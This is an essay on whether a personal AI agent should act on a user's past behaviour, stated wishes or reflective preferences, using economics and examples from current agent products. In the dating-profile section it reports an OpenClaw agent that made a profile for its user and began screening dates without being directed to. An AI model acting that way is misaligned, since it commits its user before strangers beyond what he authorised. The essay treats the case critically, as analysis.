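# Whose preferences should a personal AI agent with a long memory act on?

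## What does a personal proxy agent do, and why is it unclear what its user wants?

A personal AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person over a long period. Unlike a chatbot that only answers typed questions, it can open that person's inbox, calendar and shopping accounts, work in the background, and take steps that nobody requested that day. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Such an agent becomes a proxy agent when it deals with other people in its user's name, by answering their messages, accepting or declining their proposals, or bargaining with them. Recipients have good reason to treat its messages as the user's own word.

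To act well in someone's name, the agent needs some idea of what that person wants. This is often easy to work out. If a traveller always books the aisle seat, says she likes it, and would still like it after an hour's thought, her agent can safely choose it. But people also do things they say they want to stop doing, and say things they have not thought through. The agent then still has to send one reply, even though what its user does, says, and would want on reflection may call for different ones.

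### The agents on sale in autumn 2026

Meta released its agent Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, for example to get a higher price for a user's car or to lower a bill. It can suggest a dinner party menu using the friends' dietary restrictions stored in its memory, and send the invitations. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse had 4 million users in early October, about a month after its release.

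OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents it calls dots. Its announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes a dot as "an extension of you", and the Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says a dot will learn its user's preferences and way of thinking and deliver work as if the user had finished it. Dots have been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide since December 2. One use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts, which affects other people's plans. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that a dot used by Casey Newton, a journalist at the newsletter Platformer, declined a request from a radio show because it clashed with his schedule.

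Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes an agent that the user messages like a contact and that handles the inbox, the calendar and follow-ups. In October it was a research preview that paying subscribers could reach only through a waitlist, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Google announced Gemini Spark at its 2026 developer conference. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) gives the example of a parent who has Spark read the emails from a child's school, pull out the deadlines and send both parents a daily digest. Spark can also draft the email that starts a project at work.

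These commercial products came after OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that Peter Steinberger created in November 2025 and that a foundation now looks after. Mithun MK explains in *Your AI agent will run your errands* that users run it on their own hardware or a cheap rented server, connect it to their messaging apps, calendar, email and files, and then largely leave it to work alone. The core of such an agent is a text file, often named soul.md, that sets out what the agent should value and what it must not do without asking. Muse has a similar file, and Nat Friedman, a Meta employee, calls Muse "heavily inspired as a product by openclaw" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*). Users can use this file to write down what should guide the agent, but the agent will also keep collecting material that they never wrote.

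### From a remark to an act

The agent extracts a fact or preference from something the user mentions, stores it, retrieves it later, and acts on it.

OpenAI has described the first step for ChatGPT in some detail. When memory launched in April 2024, ChatGPT saved details only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process that picks out useful material from past chats without the user asking. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents the 2026 version, which builds the whole memory on that process. The company wants it to capture instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints (the user is vegetarian), and implicit preferences. In its example of an implicit preference, a user mentions living near San Francisco, and the system concludes that she wants local suggestions.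 That is a safe guess, but she never said she wanted them.

The system then usually stores a sentence. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe agents' memories as typically "discrete inferences the agent concludes about the user", which the system keeps in ordinary language and feeds back to the agent as context. These sentences can change over time. For example, ChatGPT's memory should turn "You're going to Singapore in July" into a statement about the past once the trip is over.

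According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to help, rather than searching the user's whole history for every answer. It can look in past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A stored fact may therefore affect one decision but not the next. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that orders a spring roll with peanut sauce because the user's allergy never came up during the task. An agent may also act on very little evidence. Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once".

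At the second step, storage, an inference can start to look like something the user said. "The user prefers short replies" reads the same whether she said it or the software inferred it from a week of hurried messages. ChatGPT's saved memories include both details the user asked it to keep and details it saved on its own as useful context. OpenAI gives users some help in telling them apart, with a list of sources that can appear under a response and lead back to the chat, file or email behind it. But the company warns that the list may not show every factor, and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details. Frazier and Joseph also worry that a colleague or spouse might add a line to a user's stored memory without the user's knowledge.

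Muse is designed to go further in this direction. TIME analysed the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in Muse's file browser. Each hour Muse updates pages on its user and on the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, including how they met and what they have quarrelled about. Each night it analyses the day's conversations. The instructions direct it to infer the user's goals, including those the user has "not said out loud", and to note which prompts get a response. One example reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The pages on contacts also cover ways to strengthen each connection, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings, which establish what Meta tells Muse to write down but not how often the inferred goals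 are right.

A user who finds a wrong entry can correct it, but the correction may not last. Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT leaves the original chat in place, and OpenAI says that if a user turns memory off and then back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message that contained it. A system that keeps rereading these chats and messages could reach the same wrong conclusion again.

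An agent can identify a user's habit correctly and still be wrong to assume that the user wants to keep it. In another of Frazier and Joseph's examples, an agent notices that its user goes to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings. It starts to reserve a table whenever the calendar looks full, even though the user is trying to drink less.

### Recommending and acting

If that agent had only suggested the pub, the user could have ignored the suggestion, and nobody else would have heard of it. But a sent message commits the user in front of other people. The host buys food for one more guest, or the brother reads a refusal. The user can write again to explain, but the other person has already read the first message.

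An agent can move from recommending to acting within a single task. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse find an important email he had missed, draft a reply, edit the draft with him and send it. Until Muse sent the reply, he could have abandoned it without hurting his standing with the sender.

The companies know this, and most of their safeguards apply at that last step. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and users choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. Google designed Spark to ask before it spends money, sends email, or adds events to a calendar. OpenAI leaves more to the user. According to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own, with custom rules and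 a separate check before it acts. In practice, the permissions grow with use. Voorhees writes in *OpenAI's Dots* that his dot started with little access and asked for more as tasks required it, at a pace he found natural.

Approval steps make an unwanted message less likely, and for a purchase they may be all that anyone needs. They are less useful for working out what the user wants, because the agent has already drafted a yes or a no by the time the approval screen appears, and a busy user may well accept whichever is there. They also cover only what goes out, and some of the most consequential things an agent can do to a relationship involve sending nothing. Google's Daily Brief, a companion to Spark, sorts a user's inbox and calendar into a short digest each morning and ranks the items by the user's goals. If an agent ranks an invitation last because its user never answers that sender,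 the invitation may lapse without an approval screen ever appearing.

### Dana's invitation

Dana, an invented user, has an agent that is allowed to read and reply to her messages. She has ignored her brother's messages for two years, but she has told the agent that she wants to be closer to her family. Now her brother sends her an invitation.

This is close to the situation Meta has in mind for its product. In a post that Reece quotes, Alexandr Wang explains why he is building Muse. He begins with the claim "Most people never say what they want", and the first unspoken wish he lists is more time with family. Dana has said she wants this, but her agent still has trouble choosing a reply because three guides to her wishes point to different ones.

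One guide is the behavioural record, the stored history of the user's replies, purchases, cancellations, clicks and silences. (Economists call a preference inferred from a person's actual choices a revealed preference.) An agent that followed the record would do as Dana has done and leave the invitation unanswered, or place it so low in her digest that she might miss it. Even a polite refusal would go beyond the record, because in these two years Dana has just not replied to her brother and has never refused him anything.

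The agent could instead follow her stated preference. It would then accept, or at least send a friendly answer and ask about dates. Even then, the agent has to interpret what Dana meant by "family". She may have been thinking of her mother, or of everyone except him.

The remaining guide is Dana's reflective preference, which is what she would want after thinking the matter through with the relevant information. The agent cannot look this up and must predict it, which depends on why she went silent. Perhaps she missed one message, felt bad about it, and found each later one harder to answer. In that case she would probably be glad if the agent accepted. Or perhaps he lied to her about money, and she would want the rest of the family back without him. Her inbox could look identical in both cases. An agent following this guide would accept in the first case and decline in the second. If it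 could not tell which case it faced, it would have reason to show Dana the invitation alongside her remark about her family and let her think before either of them replied.

The memory system can hide the conflict altogether. Dana's agent might store two notes, "Dana avoids contact with her brother" and "Dana wants to be closer to her family", without showing that the software inferred the first from her silence and that she said the second herself. If the agent retrieves only the first when the invitation arrives, it will draft a refusal that seems to rest on Dana's own wishes.

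### A dating profile nobody ordered

A case from February 2026 suggests that better inference wouldn't solve all this, and that an agent shouldn't go ahead just because it has correctly identified what Dana wants. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student, had set up an OpenClaw agent because he "wanted to explore its capabilities". He told it to join Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to one another, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began to screen potential dates. Luo had not directed it to do this, according to a story from the news agency AFP in the Taipei Times.

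The agent had guessed Luo's goal correctly. "Yes, I am looking for love," he told AFP. But he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". It described him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you had mentioned a problem, then take you out at midnight to see the city lights.

This is one case, and it rests on Luo's own account. His instruction was also loose, since "other platforms", read literally, can include a dating site. An agent with a strict approval rule might have stopped to ask. Still, the fact that Luo wanted love did not mean he wanted to start looking that week, on that site, or through software. It also did not show how he wanted to appear to strangers, who were meanwhile judging him by a portrait he had not approved. For some people, choosing how to present themselves is part of what they want from courtship, and an agent that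 does it for them takes that away even if it finds a good match.

Dana's agent could be in the same position. It might correctly conclude that she wants her brother back in her life and accept his invitation within a minute, even though she might have wanted to write the reply herself.

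## What does past behaviour show about what a person wants?

Economists infer people's preferences from records of their choices, and for almost ninety years they and their critics have argued over what those records prove. Most of that argument also applies to a proxy agent, since it concerns what anyone can learn about a person from her choices alone.

### Samuelson's axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without referring to the consumer's mind. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, roughly the satisfaction a person gets from a good, but nobody knew how to measure it. As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson wanted to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis" and start from people's observable behaviour.

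His central condition, later known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who chooses x when y is available does not choose y when x is available. A commuter breaks the axiom if she takes the train one day when the bus is also running and takes the bus another day when the train is also running.

This condition was not enough for Samuelson to derive everything the older theory implied about demand. Hendrik Houthakker managed it in 1950 with a stronger axiom, which also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now use these tools to predict what people would choose in situations not yet observed. A personal agent does something similar, less formally, when it uses a year of bookings to predict which hotel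 its user would pick in a town she has never visited.

For predicting someone's choices, "preference" can simply mean a pattern in them, and the test is whether the predictions are correct. An economist who concludes that a person is better off with x because she chose x over y is making a further claim about her welfare, which consistent choices alone cannot justify. A patient who takes the wrong one of two pills every morning for a year is perfectly consistent by the weak axiom of revealed preference. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and notes that economic policy analysis almost always treats the two as identical.

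So inferring a person's welfare from her choices requires a further premise. The premise might be that people generally choose what is good for them, or that their choices deserve respect because they are theirs. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) adopt the second premise in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, but it gives a proxy agent less support than one might expect. If Dana's choices deserve respect because she made them, that reason does not extend to a reply her agent sends based on a prediction, since she did not choose it. Her agent may be right that she would ignore the invitation, but if it therefore hides the invitation, she loses her one chance to answer.

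### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubted that the axiom was even a good test of consistency. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known example. A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket (y) or take nothing (x). She has good manners and takes nothing. Had there been two apples, y and z, she would have taken y. If C stands for what she chooses from a set of options, then:

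C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

Suppose a guest likes apples but won't take the last one. If the basket holds one apple, she takes nothing. If a second apple is added, she takes the first one, although she could still have taken nothing. Her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference and most of the other standard conditions for consistent choice, yet they aren't irrational. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

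In another of his examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, having learned something about the host from the extra option. Similarly, a user might accept a dinner invitation, but decline it if the host mentions that guests can also hear about an investment opportunity.

One way to keep the axiom is to describe the options in more detail. "The last apple" and "one apple of two" would then be different options, and the guest wants only the second. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if the description of an option includes every feature of the situation, each option appears in only one decision, so past choices offer no guidance about new ones. Bossert and Suzumura instead write the norm down separately, as a list of options that a person may not take from particular sets. The guest's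 list has one entry, which forbids taking y from the basket that holds only y. A preference explains her behaviour if whatever she picks is at least as good as everything else the norm allows. Under that definition, her choices are consistent again.

A record of past choices does not show which of them reflect what the person wants, so somebody still has to list the cases in which behaviour is a poor guide. This is a bigger problem for messages than for shopping, because manners govern much of what people write to each other. Suppose a user accepts every invitation from her manager and declines half of those from her friends. She may feel that she cannot refuse her manager, but an agent going by the record alone would conclude that she prefers his company.

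Sen had already attacked the link between choice and welfare in "Rational Fools" (1977). According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, the essay's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's trouble makes her own life worse, so that helping also makes her feel better. She acts from commitment when she helps because she thinks she should, even though she expects to be worse off. An observer would record the same act in both cases. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen wrote that people may balance several concerns when they choose, and that their own welfare may be only one of these.

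Suppose a woman visits her difficult father every Sunday out of commitment. An agent that assumed she enjoyed the visits might arrange more of them. If it noticed how miserable she sounds on Sunday evenings, it might start making excuses for her not to go. She would object to both. Because she goes out of commitment, her visits are poor evidence of her welfare but excellent evidence of what she wants the agent to do for her, which gives it a reason to follow the record.

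### What the person believed

Beck borrows another example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. It would be a mistake to infer that she likes wasabi and serve it to her again. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, makes the general point that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. To infer Sam's preference from her choice, an observer must know what she thought was on the spoon. In an earlier paper, *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman had argued that revealed preference is an unclear notion and that economists should abandon it.

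Several philosophers have recently defended the view that a preference in economics is nothing more than a pattern in choice, so economists need no risky inference from behaviour to a hidden mental state. Beck replies that a safer inference is worth little if its results fail to predict what people do once their beliefs change. He adds that such a preference could not explain anything, since "she chose the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" would mean only that she chose it because she chose it. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks Hausman concedes too much. He argues that even an observer who knew a person's beliefs could not infer her preferences from her choices, because belief and preference together are not enough to produce a choice.

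Dana may ignore her brother's messages because she believes he writes only when he needs money, and she doesn't want to lend him any. That would give her no reason to refuse the invitation if it asks for nothing. Samuelson's economist, who had only her choices to work with, could never have found this out. Her agent might, because it also stores what she tells other people and can use her words to interpret her behaviour. It could learn more about her reasons from one message to a friend, complaining that her brother is broke again, than from two years of unanswered messages.

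### When choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues treat choices as evidence of what people want. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, they write, she reveals a legitimate preference, and ice cream parlours should cater to it. They are more doubtful about what a worker reveals when she puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as a preference. Beshears and colleagues name five conditions under which people's choices are likely to differ from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose good and bad effects come at different times.

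Evidence on passive choice comes from four American companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after starting work, even though three of the four companies added a large contribution. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Enrolment alone is therefore an unreliable guide to whether employees wanted the pension, because it would suggest that most did not want it before the change and nearly all did afterwards.

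The default in an inbox is silence unless Dana writes, so her record resembles that of the employees who never signed up. Beshears and colleagues also explain how such a delay can grow. A person who plans to act soon loses almost nothing by waiting one more day, but she can repeat that reasoning daily until the total loss is large. On most days of the past two years, Dana could have intended to answer her brother.

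Complexity makes people more likely to stay with the default. Across retirement plans, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on the menu. When two firms offered employees who had not enrolled a single ready-made option, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, although the full menu was as long as before. A first message after two years of silence is also hard to write, because Dana has to decide whether to apologise, whether to explain, and how warm to sound. It would be rash to infer just from her not writing that she does not want to be in touch.

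People learn from experience when feedback comes quickly. Paying a late fee teaches them to return rented videos on time. With retirement saving, the lesson comes too late to use, and people learn surprisingly little from the misfortunes of others. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and wiped out the company stock in their employees' retirement accounts, workers at other firms did little to reduce their own holdings of company stock. Experience also teaches little about rare decisions. Few people, for example, have made up with an estranged brother often enough to know how it tends to turn out.

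Past purchases may reflect marketing. Fees on funds that track the same share index differ by a factor of about ten, and better service does not explain the gap. An agent that renews whatever its user bought last year may be repeating a choice the user made because of a good advertisement.

An agent should therefore give some entries in the record far more weight than others. A traveller who always books the aisle seat chooses actively, from a handful of options, many times a year, and finds out within hours whether she chose well. None of this is true of Dana's silence towards her brother. Blocking his number, or pulling out of a family weekend on hearing that he was coming, would be better evidence that she wanted to avoid him, because either would have taken a decision. If she had opened each of his messages within a minute and twice begun a reply, that would suggest she wanted contact.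 An agent that records all of these as "ignores her brother" loses most of the information in them.

### Ranking only what a person never reverses

Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the standard, but they don't rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict. They divide every decision into the options and the "ancillary conditions". Ancillary conditions are features of the situation, such as the time of the decision, the order of the options, or the default, that may change what a person picks but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant. Under their rule, written xP\*y, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

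Consider a user whose friends often ask her to dinner on Fridays. When she reads the invitation at midday she accepts, and when she reads it at midnight she declines. Let x be going to the dinner and y be staying at home:

C({x, y}, midday) = {x}

C({x, y}, midnight) = {y}

She has chosen each option while the other was available, so the rule does not rank them, and her agent cannot use it to choose between them. The rule can still exclude other options. Suppose the sales team also has drinks (z) on some Fridays, and she has never chosen them, at any hour, when she could have gone to the dinner or stayed at home. Then xP\*z and yP\*z, and the agent has good grounds to decline the drinks.

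Choices alone cannot show whether the midday answer is the real one. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a closely related case, in which a person chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the advance choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. An economist may remove one set of choices from the data, for example because the situation confused or manipulated the person, but Bernheim and Rangel want an explicit justification for doing so.

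They also give a reason, directly relevant to proxies, for treating the time of choice as a condition rather than as part of the option. If a planner must give someone a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would choose, because red means the same whoever chooses. But if the option is "the dinner, chosen by her at midday", it no longer exists once she hands the decision over, and she can only get the dinner as chosen by somebody else. Likewise, if Dana would value having written a reply herself, the agent can't learn from her record, however complete, how she would rank a reply that the agent wrote.

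Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's strict rankings never form a cycle, so an agent that follows them cannot lead its user through a series of supposed improvements back to where she started. They also prove that, of all the rules that never overrule a choice the user made, this one ranks the most pairs of options. To rank more pairs, an agent would have to treat some of its user's choices as mistakes.

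The rule often produces no ranking. A single acceptance among fifty refusals prevents one, even if the user pressed the wrong button. A longer memory makes this worse. Because the rule allows no exceptions, each new observation can remove a ranking but never add one, so an agent may be able to rank fewer options after ten years than after ten weeks. Bernheim and Rangel accept that inconsistencies across every conceivable situation might make choice "essentially useless" as a guide, so they allow for counting only some choices.

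In a later paper, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach. He argues that useful theories of behaviour generally assume a substantial degree of coherence in people's choices, so the rule can still rank many options. He also thinks the alternatives are worse, because both inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. This is a reasonable defence for an economist comparing taxes, since a partial ranking can still eliminate many bad policies. It helps a proxy agent less, because the coherent parts of the record cover choices like aisle seats and drinks with the sales team, which the agent was unlikely to get wrong anyway.

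Dana's case exposes a different weakness. She never replied when she could have, so the rule, read literally, implies that she prefers silence to replying. But her choices were consistent because silence was the default every time. If her agent had shown her a friendly draft that would be sent unless she stopped it, she might have let it go, as most of the employees stayed in a pension plan they would never have joined.

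### The bowl of chips

Unlike the economists discussed so far, recommender systems use what they infer from a person's behaviour to decide which posts or videos to show her next. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces the problem of inferring wants from behaviour with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of him. The host can't tell whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without this doubt.

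The model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user actually wants. The user goes through a stream of items. Each item is worth v to System 2 on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, System 2 remains interested with probability q. System 1 finds each item irresistible with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

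A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as system 1 keeps reaching for one more. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

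Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 sees this coming and the user stays away altogether.

With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give the following results.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 1 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 items | 1.5 |
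| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 items | 0.5 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.7 | none, the user quits | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length could not distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes lengthen the session by half an item, but one raises the user's benefit by half and the other cuts it in half. If the platform kept making its content harder to put down, it would record steadily longer sessions until the user suddenly left. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it harms them because it assumes that what they do shows what they want.

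The same confusion could arise in a personal agent. Meta gives the example of a Muse user who responds better to nudges after 10 PM. This might be because she finally has time to think or because she is too tired to resist, and the response rate would be the same in either case.

The argument depends on siding with system 2. Someone who thinks that people see the value of entertainment most clearly while they are enjoying it would reject that assumption, and the formulas can't prove it. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against treating every impulse as harmful. A good host can still serve chips, but he learns which foods cause trouble and, for those, treats an empty bowl as weaker evidence of what his guests want. Their model covers people who do too much of something, whereas Dana may do too little, but an impulse to swipe away a difficult message could hide her considered wishes just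 as well.

### Learning from automatic behaviour

People's snap decisions are also typically more prejudiced than their slow ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms that learn from fast behaviour pick up this prejudice. In their laboratory experiment, described in a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, participants made choices about movie reviews, and some were randomly assigned to rush. The rushed participants showed an especially strong preference for their own group. The researchers then trained a recommender algorithm on the responses. The algorithm showed more bias against the other group when it was trained on rushed choices, and this bias was even greater than the participants' own.

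Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learned from how people react to friends' posts, which they do fairly automatically, while People You May Know learned from whom they choose as friends, which takes more thought. The audit found significant bias in News Feed. White users, for example, were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to see posts by their Hindu friends. The audit could not detect significant bias in People You May Know. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the audit alone could not establish that the speed of the behaviour caused the difference in bias. The experiment provides stronger evidence about the cause because it randomly assigned who had to hurry.

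These were ranking systems of the early 2020s. An agent that writes notes about its user in plain English works differently, but it can learn from the same kind of behaviour. Suppose an agent sorts the morning's messages by how quickly its user has answered each sender in the past. If she tends to answer people like herself first, without noticing it, a new colleague from abroad may slip down the list day after day. Without the agent, she might occasionally have noticed the habit and written back. The agent would apply the habit every morning, and she would no longer see the messages that might have made her notice it.

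### The case for following the record

Behaviour is still useful evidence, because it often takes more effort or sacrifice than talk. Anyone can tell an agent that she wants to be closer to her family, perhaps because people are expected to say so. A woman who drives six hours every month to see her mother gives up a lot to do it, and few people would keep that up just to impress an agent. An outsider would also find it harder to fake years of such trips than to insert a false sentence into an agent's memory. This argument applies only to behaviour that takes effort or sacrifice, and Dana's silence took none, at least on any given day.

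Behaviour can also reveal things that people cannot put into words. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues sharply criticise algorithms that learn only from what users do. They argue that such algorithms may pick up habits that users no longer endorse, and point out that most smokers want to quit. But they also reject relying on stated preferences instead, because decades of psychological research show that people often cannot explain what they prefer. Someone may know at once that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how she decided. Probably few users could write down the rules for the tone they take with each friend, but an agent could learn a fair amount about it from a few hundred of their messages.

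The most important argument for having an agent follow the past behaviour of the person it acts for is that this limits the agent's discretion. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point about economists, who under their approach may not invent a measure of well-being that conflicts with what people choose. An agent that may set behaviour aside whenever it infers a deeper wish could justify almost anything, including actions that benefit the company that built it. If it has to follow past behaviour, the user can compare what it did with what she used to do.

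That check is weaker than it looks, because someone must still decide which parts of the record count and how to describe them. "Avoids her brother" and "leaves long personal messages unanswered" may fit Dana's inbox equally well, but they lead to different replies. Still, an agent must give reasons for departing from the record, and some reasons are better than others. Dana's agent might discount her silence because silence was the default, a reason she can examine and reject. But if it discounts her silence because its makers think families ought to make up, it is acting on the makers' preferences instead of hers.

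## When do a user's own words guide an agent better than the record?

Dana has told her agent that she wants to be closer to her family, which gives it one good reason to doubt that her silence shows what she wants. An agent that relies on this stated preference isn't inventing a deeper wish for her. But people leave things out when they describe what they want, and sometimes they describe the person they would like to be, so her agent also needs to know how far it can trust the remark.

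### What words add

A user can tell her agent the reasons for her choices. Suppose she always takes the train to Edinburgh, and her past bookings don't show why. If she says flying makes her ill, the agent should keep booking trains even when flights are cheap, and it should look for a ferry when she plans a holiday on an island. If she says the train costs less, it should book a flight as soon as one is cheaper.

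A user's words can also cover situations that have never come up. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) points out that a person may be unable to specify every step of a task in advance, so it helps that she can give an AI system a goal and some constraints and let it find the means. Dana's remark is such a goal. It mentions no particular message or relative, but it applies to the first invitation her brother sends.

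A user's limits are especially hard to infer from behaviour. If a user has sold three old bicycles for $150, $180 and $200, those sales don't show whether she would have taken $120. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for simulated users with landlords, insurers, refund desks and other people's agents. Each user gives the agent a mandate, which includes an offer it may accept at once and a value it must never go below. In 47% of the situations, the mandate also forbids the agent to mention one sensitive fact that it might otherwise use. A tenant who has never told a landlord about her divorce may be keeping it private, or it may never have come up, so she has to tell her agent if she doesn't want it mentioned.

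Finally, a user can withdraw an old wish in a sentence. If a user who has ordered wine every week for three years says "I've stopped drinking", her agent should stop ordering it that day. An agent that learned only from behaviour might keep ordering until she had cancelled several deliveries. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, summarises a working paper by Michael Schrage as warning that an agent perfectly aligned to what its user wanted yesterday "can quietly lock you into being that person". Stored statements can have the same effect. If Dana made her remark a year ago and has since quarrelled with her mother, she may no longer mean it, and she may not think to tell her agent.

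### Gaps and flattering answers

Instructions are usually incomplete. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who asks her agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents learned what each employee wanted from an interview of less than ten minutes, then closed deals without checking back. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well but did not know that he had no use for a second one. His purchase history might have prevented the mistake, so an agent can also use the record to fill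 gaps in what its user tells it.

People also tend to describe themselves in ways that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) showed people descriptions of themselves that an AI system had written from their survey answers. The descriptions were mostly flattering. One participant read that he was environmentally responsible and said that "whether I really am is another matter". He corrected the description, but he could easily have left it alone. Dana's remark about her family could be biased in the same way.

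Another problem is hypothetical bias, the tendency to answer differently when a choice is only imaginary. In January, it is easy to say yes to a family weekend in June. Dana may sincerely want to be closer to her family until that means having dinner with a particular brother.

### Answers made up on the spot

In all of these problems, the user has a preference and reports it badly. But the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people may not have a preference until somebody asks.

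Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the bets are worth $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

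A student who prefers the safer bet should also ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They typically rated their preferences as fairly strong, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds.

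The effect was hard to eliminate. Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* how he and Lichtenstein found it again among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the safer of two bets asked a higher price for the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen possible objections and ran experiments designed to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Reversals also occur without gambling. When researchers offered people either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

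Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question draws their attention to. An agent helping someone find a flat could therefore get one ranking by asking which flat she likes better and the opposite ranking by asking how much rent she would pay for each. Even if she answered both questions honestly, the agent's wording would have influenced the result.

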